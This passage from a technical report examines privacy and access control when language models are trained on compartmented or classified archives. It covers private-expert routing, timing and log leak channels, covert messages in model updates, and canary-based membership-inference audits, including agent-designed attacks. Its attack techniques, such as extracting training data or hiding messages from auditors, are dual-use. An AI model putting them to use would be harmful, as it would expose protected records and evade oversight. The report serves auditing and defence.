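| Tiwari and colleagues, with clustering | The grouping of compartments | Probably not |
| FlexOlmo, without the last router step | Nowhere, once the expert is gone | Yes |
| FlexOlmo, with that step | The router's rows | No |
| Roland and colleagues, main method | The shared core | No |
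| Roland and colleagues, adapters on a frozen core | Nowhere | Yes |
| DOMBA | Both models | No |

Tiwari and colleagues also define a middle option, in which changing everything in the forbidden compartments can alter the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. They leave building such a system to future work. Because the system would protect whole compartments, it would have the same conflict between protection and usefulness as differential privacy for a whole site.

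### Making sure a forbidden expert stays off

An exact guarantee still depends on software that switches off the right experts. Huang and Singh (2026) tested this switching in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model already built from experts, and added 32 private experts near its end. A trusted service outside the conversation decides whether the user has access, so the user can't change the decision by typing. The software then chooses the public or private group before the router selects any experts. If the permission is missing or badly formed, such as the text "true" instead of a proper yes-or-no value, the software treats it as a refusal.

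They tried 64 attack scenarios, including users who impersonated administrators and batches that mixed permitted and refused requests. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the software should have refused access. They confirmed this with separate monitors attached to the experts.

An ordinary adapter of almost exactly the same size did worse. The software was told to disable it for refused requests, but it still ran 1,225 times. That was only 0.04% as often as it ran for permitted requests, but noninterference allows no runs at all for refused ones. The adapter's outputs looked right when access was restored, so a test of the answers alone could have missed the fault.

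Comparing answers can also raise false alarms. In one set of 100 questions, 99 of the refused answers differed from those of the plain public model, even though no private expert had run. Huang and Singh say that processing requests in different batches can cause small numerical differences. An accreditor should therefore ask for both the answers and records of which weights ran.

The private experts improved the use of software tools by 5.0 and 21.3 percentage points on two Qwen tests, and by 27.0 points on a test with a DeepSeek model. On a further test, which the team kept sealed until the end, the score fell by 0.6 points. The method kept the experts separate more reliably than it made them useful. The study had only one private group, so it didn't test a user who may access compartments A and B but not C.

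### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof assumes the labels are correct. If an A report quotes a C report, A's expert learns the quotation and may repeat it to anyone cleared for A. Missing labels are worse, because an unlabelled document may go into the shared model. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, models meant to exclude a subject predicted its text as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. This was true of both separately filtered models and adapters on a frozen core. Their own method kept the figure to 60%, because unlabelled text tended to update the module that already handled its subject. A method without an exact guarantee can therefore leak less than one with a guarantee if the labels are bad enough.

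Every shared component has to be free of restricted data, including easily overlooked ones such as the tokenizer, the list of word fragments that a model reads and writes. If its makers built it from all the archives, it could contain C's code name as a single entry. Later training can also introduce restricted data. If an agency uses conversations with users from every compartment to improve how the shared model responds, that model is no longer trained only on public data. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how such training would affect the separation in their models.

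The guarantee also assumes that users can reach the model only through the software that enforces the access list. Someone who copies all the weights can run C's expert directly. Huang and Singh say an operator also has to trust parts such as the identity service, the routing code and the separation of caches (stored intermediate results that could carry information from a permitted request into a refused one). The safest arrangement is to keep C's expert off any machine that serves people without access to C, so that a faulty switch there can't turn it on. This requires more machines, but agencies with separate classified networks already have some of them.

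### What compartments lose by learning apart

Some questions need information from several compartments, and separate experts answer them badly. Alabdulkareem and colleagues built three small databases on unrelated subjects and trained Llama-2-7B to turn English questions into database queries. A model trained on all three databases, but never on questions that combined them, correctly answered at most 1.7% of questions that required two or three databases. When the training data included such questions, it answered 98% to 100% of them correctly.

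Neither of those models was secure, but they show that the examples linking the databases mattered more than access to all three. In a compartmented archive, only someone cleared for both compartments may write such examples. An agency could train an extra expert on these examples and restrict it to people with both clearances. Doing this for every pair among 50 compartments would take 1,225 more experts, so it makes sense only for combinations that many people use.

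Alabdulkareem and colleagues also tried combining separate parts by running each one in full and taking its strongest predictions. This produced queries closer to the correct ones than adding the parts' weights together did. The queries were also closer than those from the insecure model that had never seen combined questions, but the paper doesn't report how many were fully correct.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested the common explanation that merged adapters interfere with each other because their weight changes point in overlapping directions. If so, a merging method that handles directions more carefully should help. On a test of factual questions, plain averaging and the more careful method both scored about 0.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 1.2% on Mistral-7B. The amount of overlap didn't predict how well a merger worked. The team suspect that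 the adapters interfere through the layers they share, where small changes can have effects that don't simply add up. In their tables, the benefit of a single adapter on that test ranges from 1 to 12 percentage points, so the tables don't show how much of that benefit is lost in merging.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also warn that an observer could often tell which text belonged to an active adapter's subject, with a score of 0.65 where 0.5 is chance. This score covers only what active adapters reveal, and an analyst who is allowed to use an adapter is also allowed to read the files behind it. The leak would matter if the analyst passed the model's output to someone else.

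Several other designs use the same kind of merging. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which gives each access level its own adapter and combines the permitted ones when a user asks a question. Better results so far have come from running several experts and combining their outputs, as Tiwari and colleagues do, or from training each expert to work with a shared model, as in FlexOlmo.

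Better merging would help only people who hold several clearances. Chandler's builders wanted staff at each weapons laboratory to benefit from the other two laboratories' knowledge, but with separate experts, an engineer cleared only for Livermore's files would get exactly the same answers as if Sandia and Los Alamos had never joined.

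## Channels the proofs leave out, and what testing can show

The proof for separate experts covers the probability of each answer, but not how long the answer takes. A Livermore engineer may get the same answers whether or not Sandia joined, but still notice that a shared system slows down when Sandia is using it.

Every guarantee described so far bounds what an observer can learn from the information the designer specifies as visible. For DP-SGD, that information is a sequence of noisy updates, and for secure aggregation, it is the protocol's messages. The guarantee doesn't cover anything else that depends on restricted data and reaches the observer.

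### Timing, queues and logs

In *Privacy Foundations*, Kotevska and colleagues list the records that a supercomputer produces alongside a model. Some plausible leaks are:

| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Time taken by each round | Which sites took part |
| Job queues and computing allocations | The scale and urgency of a programme |
| Dates and sizes of saved checkpoints | The model's size, and when training paused |
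| File-system and network traffic | How much data a site is using |
| Processor load and power use | What kind of job is running |
| Audit records | Much of the above, in one place |

Kotevska and colleagues report a measurement for the first row, from fine-tuning models with up to 96 clients on an exascale supercomputer, which performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. Communication time per round rose from about 33 to about 275 seconds as the number of clients grew. The messages stayed the same size, so they attribute the increase to clients waiting for each other. If the rise was steady, each client added two or three seconds. The Department of Energy's *Scalable Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Leadership-Class Systems* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that communication overhead also grows roughly in proportion to model size, so timing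 could also give clues about what the sites are training.

This shows that completion time is a channel, because it depends on who takes part and anyone who can time the rounds can observe it. Nobody used the times to work out whether a particular institution took part, so this doesn't demonstrate an attack. Kotevska and colleagues propose building test consortia that each leave out one institution, then measuring how much better than chance an observer can use completion times alone to tell whether an institution took part.

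Real federations might make this easier or harder. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026) reports substantial differences in speed, communication cost and queueing among four Department of Energy machines, which might make a site recognisable. But Kotevska and colleagues, in *From Pilots to Production*, found that queue delays vary unpredictably and can take up most of the training time. These delays obscure the timing, but they aren't calibrated to hide anything, and a long delay may itself reveal that a laboratory is busy. They also describe FedQueue, a faster protocol that takes each site's queue delay into account, so its operator would have to consider who can see those delays.

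The obvious defence is a fixed timetable, in which every site sends a message of the same size in every round, containing only zeros if it has nothing to contribute, and the round ends at a set time. Secure aggregation stops the aggregator from seeing which updates are zero. On the exascale system, every round would have to last at least 275 seconds, even if it could have finished in 33. A site whose job is stuck in a queue may still miss the deadline, which others would notice.

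Logs and checkpoints can also leak restricted information. The proof for DP-SGD assumes that the observer sees every noisy update, so saving the resulting weights reveals nothing extra. But a checkpoint used to restart an interrupted run often includes the state of the random number generator. An insider with that state could regenerate the noise added after the checkpoint and subtract it. A designer can prevent this by drawing privacy noise from a separate generator whose state is never saved. The training error that a site logs each round is also unprotected, because ordinary software computes it from the restricted records without adding noise.

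### Settings and software faults

People also leak information when they choose settings by looking at restricted data. Suppose a laboratory tries ten learning rates on its archive, each in a run with ε = 1, and releases only the best model. The laboratory can't claim ε = 1 for that model, because the choice depended on all ten runs. Simple addition gives a bound of ε = 10. Stopping training early because the error on secret test documents has levelled off causes the same kind of problem. Tuning on public text avoids it, though the best settings for public text may work poorly on the archive.

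Software can make such choices without anyone noticing. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random seed. In the second run, it replaces the output of every noise-adding step with the output from the first. Anything meant to be independent of the data should then be the same in both runs, so a difference points to a fault. The tool also checks whether the input to each noise-adding step changed by more than the program assumed.

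| Library | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise | It limited extreme values, then used the original data anyway | One record could have almost unlimited influence |
| Synthcity | One choice of settings reduced the noise to zero | The exact value came out |
| MOSTLY AI | Two steps each used up ε, but the software counted only one | The real cost was 2ε |
| Opacus | It calculated the expected batch size from the number of records | A setting depended on the size of the private dataset |

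More than two years earlier, someone had reported a similar problem in Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD. The team say this fault matters mainly for small datasets. They found no violations in JAX-Privacy, Google's library, but they tested only certain datasets and paths through each program. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) calls such pitfalls "privacy hazards".

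Even a correct program can violate the proof's assumptions, because computers can't represent every real number. Suppose a noise generator can produce only multiples of 0.03, and the protected value is either 5 or 6. If the output is 5.04, the value must be 6, with noise of −0.96, because 5 would require noise of 0.04, which isn't a multiple of 0.03. Under the ideal bell curve, either value could have produced this output. Here the output has probability zero if the value is 5, so no finite epsilon holds. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) credits Ilya Mironov with first discussing this weakness, and carries out a similar attack on models trained with DP-SGD. The gaps between actual floating-point numbers are far smaller than 0.03, but an attacker with the exact output can still look for them.

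One remedy is whole-number noise, which a computer can represent exactly. A federation with secure aggregation will probably need it anyway, since its updates are whole numbers. But this remedy can open a timing channel, because the time a computer takes to draw the noise can reveal how large the noise is. Another site that sees only the total time for billions of draws would learn much less than someone who can time each one.

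### When sound protections fail together

In the imaginary consortium from *Privacy Foundations*, each of the hospital's protections works as designed, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all. But none of them hides whether the hospital took part. A partner might infer that by combining the released model with the membership list and the timing of rounds.

Suppose the model and the timing each satisfy a bound of ε = 1 on what they reveal about whether the hospital took part. If the two are independent once participation and the background assumptions are fixed, the bounds add up to ε = 2. A partner who initially saw a 10% chance that the hospital took part could then become at most 45% sure. Without that independence, the two bounds don't imply a bound for the combination, as Kotevska and colleagues point out.

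Timing can also weaken differential privacy, because many proofs assume the observer doesn't know which rounds used a given person's data. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, studied a system in which a server proposes texts and users vote for the ones closest to their own records. The server sees only noisy vote totals. Each user takes part in a round with 10% probability, and this uncertainty and the noise together give ε = 1.7 for one round at δ = 0.00001. If timing revealed that a certain user took part, only the noise would protect that user's votes, and ε would rise to about 4.4 even if the noise and the accounting were correct.

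Kotevska and colleagues suggest four conditions under which secure aggregation, a tested model release and filtered messages between AI agents could be combined safely:

1. No observer sees more than one of them, or someone has analysed everything that observer sees as a whole.
2. Someone has limited what round timing and the number of participants reveal, or has included both in the release check.
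3. An agent receives nothing beyond what the released model already permits.
4. The three mechanisms share no random numbers or identifiers.

Nobody has proved the conjecture that these conditions are enough, and the imaginary consortium does not meet the second. A federation will usually fail the simple version of the first, because every site receives the weights and can time the rounds. Its designer would then have to analyse the weights and the timing together.

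The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of channels. Kotevska and colleagues think analyzing them is still manageable, because most observers fall into a few roles, such as partner, operator or auditor, and only channels that share an observer need joint analysis. But reviewers cannot show that their list of channels is complete.

### Messages hidden on purpose

A dishonest site, or software that someone has tampered with, could also deliberately send information through model updates. The recipient might be a colleague at another site who receives every global model. To everyone else, the updates could look like ordinary training results.

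Most of the guarantees assume that the sites and software follow the protocol. Secure aggregation protects honest sites' updates, but a dishonest site can submit any numbers. Differential privacy for documents assumes that the software clips the gradients and adds the noise. The proof for separate experts assumes that each expert trained only on permitted files. Trusted hardware can attest to which program ran, but Kotevska and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the program enforced the right policy.

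To reduce the risk from software, Kotevska and colleagues recommend in *From Pilots to Production* that several reviewers sign each program and that each site decide which reviewers to trust. This avoids relying on one central reviewer, but it doesn't help if a trusted reviewer misses something.

A covert channel is a path that can carry information although nobody intended it for communication. In classical covert-channel analysis, a designer looks for everything that one party can affect and another can observe, and estimates how many bits per second could pass through it. The designer then closes the channel, slows it down or monitors it. Under the Orange Book, the Pentagon's 1985 criteria for secure computers, a covert channel that carried less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings.

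That threshold is poorly suited to small, valuable secrets. A channel carrying one bit per 275-second round would be far below the threshold, but in about an hour and a half it could deliver 20 bits, enough to specify a measurement to one part in a million.

Noise can limit deliberate messages in the weights, provided the dishonest site doesn't control it. Suppose a trusted aggregator clips a site's whole update to length *C* and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *zC* to each of the *d* entries. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then limits the message to

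(d/2)·log₂(1 + 1/(d·z²)) bits per round.

For a large model this is about 0.72/z² bits per round, regardless of the number of weights or how the site encodes the message. At *z* = 1, eight rounds could carry fewer than six bits in total. This is a mathematical limit on deliberate leakage, but it requires the site-level noise that makes learning so difficult with only three laboratories, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

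### Turning an attack into a number

Auditors test a privacy claim by attacking the system themselves. They plant test records, called canaries, in the training data and hold back similar ones for comparison. They then use membership inference to guess which records the model trained on. If the software satisfies its claimed ε and δ, every such attack must obey

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

TPR is the share of planted records that the attack correctly flags, and FPR is the share of held-back records that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives a lower bound on epsilon:

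ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. If δ is negligible, the estimated lower bound on ε is ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8. Luck may explain part of the gap between the two rates, so the auditor uses the low end of the plausible range for the first, 27.2%, and the high end for the second, 6.5%. The bound is then ln(0.272/0.065), or about 1.4, with 95% confidence. This refutes a claim of ε = 1 but not a claim of ε = 2.

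The number of trials limits what an audit can detect. Even an attack that got all 2,000 models right could show only that ε is at least 5.6. Refuting a false claim of ε = 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind, even with a perfect attack.

Retraining a large language model that often is impractical. The federated trial of Chandler's 8-billion-weight version took 28 hours, so 2,000 repeats in a row would take more than six years. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a faster approach that plants many independent canaries in a single run and treats each as a separate trial. The auditor still needs to add records before training starts.

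*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing models that have already finished training. The auditor compares records known to be in the training data with others known to be outside it. The two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to training. If the first contains books from before 2020 and the second contains books from after 2023, a classifier can separate them by vocabulary without using the model. A naive audit would then report a leak even if the model had learned nothing from either group. The method estimates how easily the records can be separated without the model and corrects for it. An auditor who compared a laboratory's old reports with its new ones would need the same correction.

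### What recent audits found

The choice of canary can greatly change the result. Aketi and colleagues tried eight attacks on their voting system, with a million trials for each case. The theoretical limit on leakage was 1.695. Watching the ordinary votes of real users gave a lower bound of at most 0.27, and the best attack using natural text gave 0.68. Canaries made of random strings gave 1.11, so an auditor who had only watched ordinary votes would have measured about a quarter of the leakage that random strings revealed.

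*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write unusual but fairly natural canaries. The team fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 on Enron's emails and 3,000 of these canaries, and held back another 3,000. The new canaries gave stronger results than earlier kinds, and in tests with differential privacy they sometimes exposed leakage when no other kind gave a significant result. Testers need to know only the format of the private data, not its contents, so the method would suit a classified archive.

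The same team also tested whether it is safer to release only text that the model writes. They trained a second model on 100,000 generated emails and attacked that one. It leaked much less than the original model, but they could still reconstruct parts of some canaries.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times, then gave each model the text that came just before the secret. They recorded the lowest number of repetitions at which a model revealed at least half of the secrets:

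| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

With noise, the attacks recovered no secrets. That is encouraging, because the theory guarantees almost no protection for a secret repeated across many records. A bound of 5 per record becomes 250 for a secret in 50 records. But only 80 secrets were repeated 50 times, and recovering none of them is still consistent with a true recovery rate of nearly 4%. A different attack might also recover more. Noor and colleagues found that high scores on the usual statistical tests didn't reliably identify which secrets the model would reveal.

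Language-model agents can now design the attacks. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose ways to score a model's responses, write the code, test it and learn from the results. On scientific papers from arXiv, the best human-designed attack on the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model had an AUC of 0.547, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Within 100 attempts, the agents found an attack that scored 0.730.

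At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of training documents caught rose from 10.4% to 25.3%. If we ignore sampling error, the formula for epsilon gives a lower bound of 1.6 instead of 0.7, although the tested model hadn't changed. The attack worked well on some other kinds of text but poorly on computer code, so an auditor may need to search again for each archive. Adversaries can use the same system, and Tran and colleagues got a stronger attack when they switched to a stronger model for the agents.

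In a separate project also called *AutoMIA*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that handle both images and text. The improvement over human-designed attacks varied widely. For texts of 32 tokens, the best AUC rose from 0.702 to 0.824 on MiniGPT-4 but only from 0.809 to 0.810 on LLaVA.

Some of these gains may not reflect memorization. Tran and colleagues' best attacks on image-and-text models scored 0.752 and 0.770 on two datasets. A classifier that did not use the model scored 0.796 and 0.944, just by detecting differences between the pictures inside and outside the training set. Cebere and colleagues' correction addresses this problem.

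### What a clean audit leaves open

A privacy claim covers every possible attack, so one successful attack can refute it, while a failed attack shows only that this particular attack didn't work. A stronger canary or better-designed attack can raise the lower bound, and nobody can know whether the best one has already been found. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call low measured leakage a necessary but often insufficient condition for privacy. An audit can also measure the wrong thing. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that a model can pass the usual audits and still release a training text word for word.

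A proof and an audit work best together because the proof gives an upper limit on epsilon and the audit gives a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the software, the accounting or the assumptions must be wrong. If the two are close, a tighter proof would gain little. A wide gap, like the one between a proven limit of 250 and an attack that recovered no secrets, leaves it unclear whether the proof is too cautious or the attack too weak.

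The evidence is thinnest for large federations. Noor and colleagues tested models of up to 2 billion weights, and Mitchell and colleagues tested one of 12 billion. Cebere and colleagues' correction has been tried on only one language model, the small version of GPT-2. None of these teams audited a language model that several sites had trained together. *VaultGemma*, which its makers described in 2025 as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start, has one billion weights, while Chandler's largest version has 70 billion. The exascale study reports that accuracy held up under differential-privacy noise, but its summary gives no measurements of leakage. Newer methods that adapt the noise to lose less accuracy also lack validation at the largest scales, according to Kotevska and colleagues.

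An audit of a three-laboratory federation could begin by placing invented canaries in public text. To be realistic, it should give the attacker everything another site would have, including the model from every round, that site's own updates and how long each round took.

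## Deciding whether the trained model may leave its compartment

A proof can limit what a model leaks and an audit can estimate it, but an official with legal authority has to decide who may have the weights. In the United States, that official works under several sets of rules written mainly for documents. No public rule or guidance appears to settle whether trained weights or updates count as protected information, or to make an epsilon, a cryptographic proof or a clean audit sufficient grounds for releasing a model.

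| Rules | Wording closest to model weights | Who can permit release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526, on classified information | "Generating in new form" information that is already classified | An official with declassification authority |
| Atomic Energy Act, on Restricted Data | "All data concerning" nuclear weapon design and related subjects | The Department of Energy |
| 32 CFR 2002, on controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Information created for the government that a law or policy protects | The agency that designated it as CUI |
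| State Department export rules | Information required to design, make or operate military items | The State Department, by licence or exemption |
| Commerce Department export rules | Information necessary to develop, make or use other controlled items | The Commerce Department, by licence or exception |

### Whether weights are classified

The main text on classified information is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It was still current in September 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives cited it in a notice on CUI (ISOO, 2026). The order covers documentary material in any physical form that the government owns or controls, so a file of weights can qualify as "information". It is harder to determine whether the file contains anything classified.

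Under the order, an author who incorporates, paraphrases, restates or generates "in new form" information that is already classified is doing derivative classification, and must carry the source markings over to the new document. A model that can complete a secret report from its opening words arguably holds the report in a new form. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes MIT Technology Review's warning that surveillance reports could become "embedded into the models themselves".

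But a calculation on secret data doesn't always produce a secret. The number of spelling mistakes in an archive depends on every document in it, but usually reveals none of the facts that made the documents secret. Officials classify particular facts, and the rule that implements the order, *Part 2001* (2010) of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires classification guides to "state precisely the elements of information to be protected".

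Derivative classification under the order therefore depends on which classified facts a result contains, while the upward-flow rule labels a result according to everything that influenced it. A proof of noninterference comes close to satisfying both tests, because weights that C's files never influenced can't contain facts taken from them. A finite epsilon doesn't settle the legal question, because a small influence could still reveal a classified measurement and a large one could consist entirely of formatting habits.

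Until someone with authority rules otherwise, the cautious choice is to give the weights the markings of everything they were trained on. Someone who derives a document from several sources must list them all and carry forward the longest classification period among them. If Sandia's initial 150 million tokens were split into 1,000-token documents, the list would have 150,000 entries. A report that would identify a human source can stay classified for up to 75 years, so a model trained on one from 2026 might carry its marking until 2101. A separate rule in the eCFR also requires contractors to carry markings forward.

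Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to, and if they doubt the level, they must choose the lower one. But these rules govern original classification decisions, and anyone deriving a document must respect the decisions already made about its sources. An engineer who isn't sure whether a model memorized a Top Secret report therefore probably can't use that doubt to justify marking the weights Secret.

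Restricted Data is harder still. The order leaves it to the Atomic Energy Act, whose definition covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some other nuclear subjects. Weights trained on weapon designs fit that definition fairly easily. The act allows the Department of Energy to declassify data that it can publish without undue risk to the common defence and security. The department could consider an epsilon as evidence when judging that risk, but the act sets no mathematical threshold.

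For CUI, a contract may be the best place to settle the question. In its September notice, ISOO requires agencies to tell prime contractors how to identify CUI that the contractors develop, how to challenge a designation and how to remove the controls. Before training a model on an agency's CUI, a company can ask for those instructions to cover weights and updates.

The most relevant guidance on AI is a March notice from ISOO (2026) that covers both classified information and CUI. It bars agency staff from entering either into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to other environments that lack the necessary accreditation or protection. This could apply to a federation in which another organisation runs the aggregator, so the sites should settle accreditation for the whole network. The notice distinguishes between systems that keep learning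 from what users enter and systems that don't, but it doesn't address the status of the resulting weights. ISOO had listed no later notice on AI as of early November 2026.

Whatever their security status, the weights are probably government records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists models written by or for an agency, and copies of agency records used for training, as likely federal records. An agency needs an approved schedule before it destroys a record, and the general schedules don't yet cover collections of data kept solely for training. Individual updates might count as intermediary records, which an agency may destroy once it has used them to create the next record. A designer who plans to delete updates after every round should get that interpretation approved first.

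### When unclassified data adds up to a secret

A model trained only on unclassified text can also become classified. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association that the individual items don't, and that association meets the standard for classification. If a classification guide already covers the association, applying the guide is derivative classification. If the association is new, Part 2001 requires staff to refer it to an original classification authority, an official who can classify information in the first instance.

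The Army has acknowledged this risk for language models. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe TRACLM, a series of models fine-tuned on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. They thought TRACLM was very unlikely to produce content of a higher classification because all its training data was already public, but they called classification by compilation a risk with all language models and invited other researchers to measure it.

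Reviewers cannot check every combination by hand, because a collection of 4,300 documents contains about 9.2 million pairs and 13 billion sets of three. They can only question the model about associations they already suspect are dangerous.

Federated training makes this review harder because it may leave no one able to read all the data. One site might hold unclassified shipping schedules and another unclassified purchase orders for a rare metal. The averaged model could connect the two and reveal where a secret programme is building something. If the data were pooled, a reviewer could at least examine both sets of documents.

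Differential privacy helps when the association depends on a few documents, but not when it depends on hundreds of schedules and orders. Separate experts don't prevent the association either, since a user with access to both can still combine information from them. Someone has to decide whether each combination of compartments is safe before adding it to an access list.

### Sending updates across borders

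Export rules may apply even inside the United States if a foreign national can use the model. The State Department's definition of technical data doesn't mention model weights, but under its rules, a release can occur when a foreign person inspects a military item in a way that reveals technical data. If a foreign engineer asks a model for the tolerances of a missile part and gets the right answer, it seems reasonable to treat that answer as a release. It is less clear whether handing over the weights would count as a release before anyone asks the model a question.

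In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models in their own right, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule applied based on how much computing the training used, so it would not have determined whether a small model trained on controlled drawings counts as controlled data.

Both departments' rules make a useful exception for encrypted transfers. Sending or storing unclassified technical data doesn't count as an export if:

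- the data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient;
- no third party has the means to decrypt it;
- the encryption meets a federal standard called FIPS 140-2, or an accepted equivalent;
- nobody deliberately stores the data in Russia or certain other countries, and, under the State Department's rules, nobody deliberately sends it to a person there.

A federation could therefore route an encrypted update through a server abroad without exporting it. The exception doesn't authorise a foreign national who receives the update to read it once decrypted. Like secure aggregation, it protects an update during delivery but doesn't protect the finished model.

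If a designer uses homomorphic encryption and relies on the State Department's alternative to the FIPS standard, the encryption must have strength comparable to at least 128 bits. The 2,048-bit Paillier keys in the earlier estimate provide only about 112 bits, so the designer would need keys of about 3,072 bits. The exception also doesn't specifically address a server that calculates on encrypted data, so a cautious exporter would ask the department before relying on it.

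### How a mathematical result could count

Agencies already use cryptography to send classified data across untrusted networks, which they can do if the National Security Agency has approved the encryption. A published proof of secure aggregation doesn't provide that approval, so sites should run the protocol inside an approved encrypted link.

An original classification authority could write mathematical conditions for the finished model into a classification guide. Part 2001 lets guides specify which elements of information are unclassified. In principle, a guide could state that weights trained on a named archive, with specified software and a specified epsilon for each programme, have a lower classification than the archive. The official would still have to defend that judgement. No public guide is known to contain such an entry, though an agency might have an unpublished one.

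A site that disagrees with how an agency has marked its weights can also challenge the decision. An authorized holder's challenge must be in writing, but it need only ask why the information is or isn't classified. The agency must answer in writing within 60 days, or acknowledge the challenge and give a date for its answer. If no answer comes within 120 days, the challenger may take the matter to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. This procedure was designed for documents, but it could produce one of the first formal decisions about weights.

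An epsilon may also matter after an unauthorised disclosure, because the order allows sanctions against people who disclose classified information negligently. A sound proof and a careful audit could help show that the people responsible took care, though they wouldn't make an unauthorised release lawful. But someone who released a model after calling ε = 8 per document "mathematically private" might struggle to explain what that guaranteed for a fact that appeared in 40 documents.

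NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226) is the most detailed official guidance on such claims. It arranges the questions an evaluator should ask as a pyramid, with epsilon and the protected unit at the top, the algorithm and its accuracy below them, and security, access control and data collection at the base. A small epsilon gives little protection if an intruder can copy the original records. The guidelines also explain how to compare claims that use different protected units and where to add the noise if nobody trusts the central server, and they cover faults such as timing leaks and imprecise random numbers.

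An accreditor could use the guidelines to question a vendor, but they don't set an epsilon that makes a release acceptable. They mainly cover the privacy of people and other entities whose records appear in a dataset, so they provide no method for deciding whether a pattern across an archive is classified. NIST similarly describes output privacy in its federated-learning series as limiting what someone can learn about individuals in the training data. Under federal law, NIST's security guidelines don't apply to national security systems, which include classified ones, unless the officials responsible for those systems adopt them.

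### Three release decisions

The cases below apply the protections and rules to three kinds of federation.

| | Everyone may see the result | Users lack each other's access | Unclassified or foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Intruders and anyone outside the approved group | Users at other sites, who see every model and the timing of rounds | Anyone, for as long as copies exist |
| Protection | Weights keep the shared label and stay on approved systems | A separate expert for each compartment | No available method is enough |
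| Remaining leak | Possibly any site's data, if someone steals the weights | Timing, shared components and mislabelled documents | Repeated facts and associations between them |
| Who must accept it | The data owners and the official who authorises the system | The official who controls access to each compartment | Declassification authorities for all the sources, plus export or foreign-disclosure officials where needed |
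| Decision | Approve | Refuse one shared model, approve separate experts | Refuse, and train on releasable data instead |

#### Everyone may see the result

If three sites work at the same level and all their staff may see everything the model could reveal, the federation can justify sharing weights among them without a small epsilon, provided the weights stay inside the approved group. A shared clearance isn't enough, because the order defines need-to-know as a determination about specific classified information. An engineer who needs one material's properties doesn't automatically need an entire weapons archive. Before training begins, the sites should agree that everyone in the group has a need to know everything the model could reveal.

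Differential privacy is optional here. It would reduce the damage from a stolen copy of the model, but the loss of accuracy may be hard to justify when every authorised user may read the original data. Secure aggregation could still be worthwhile if the sites don't want the aggregator's administrators to see individual updates.

*From Pilots to Production*, by Kotevska and colleagues, recommends three pieces of evidence for deciding whether a trained model may leave its compartment: a description of the threats, a reason for each control, and a check before anyone releases the model, its metrics or its outputs. The paper also discusses TraMark, a watermarking method for tracing a leaked model back to the participant that leaked it. TraMark identified the source almost perfectly in a demonstration with ten clients and a standard set of small images. Nobody has validated this kind of tracing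 on very large models, and it helps only after a leak has happened.

The main alternative is to pool the data in one accredited facility, which would usually be simpler and, for text, would require much less data transfer. Sandia's initial share of the Chandler data was about 600 MB. Sending a 130 GB model in both directions for eight rounds would move about 2.1 TB per site, roughly 3,500 times as much. Pooling also lets staff remove duplicates and check labels across the whole collection. Federated training makes more sense if the owners can't agree to move the files, or if each wants to be able to withdraw its archive from future rounds. An agreement like the one behind Chandler can permit the exchange of weights without settling those questions.

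If staff mainly need to find and cite documents, retrieval may be enough. Each site could search its own library and return the relevant passages, which also lets users check the source. Training is more useful for unfamiliar vocabulary and skills that the model can't pick up from a few passages. The sites could start with retrieval and train only if tests on real questions showed a clear benefit.

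#### Users lack each other's access

Suppose the Iraq and China sites want to improve the same model, but their analysts may not see each other's reports. The sites should not share a single model. Differential privacy would either poorly protect facts repeated across the China archive or remove most of the benefit for the Iraq analysts. The weights would probably also need the combined label, so returning them to either site would require an exemption, and no public rule grants one based on epsilon.

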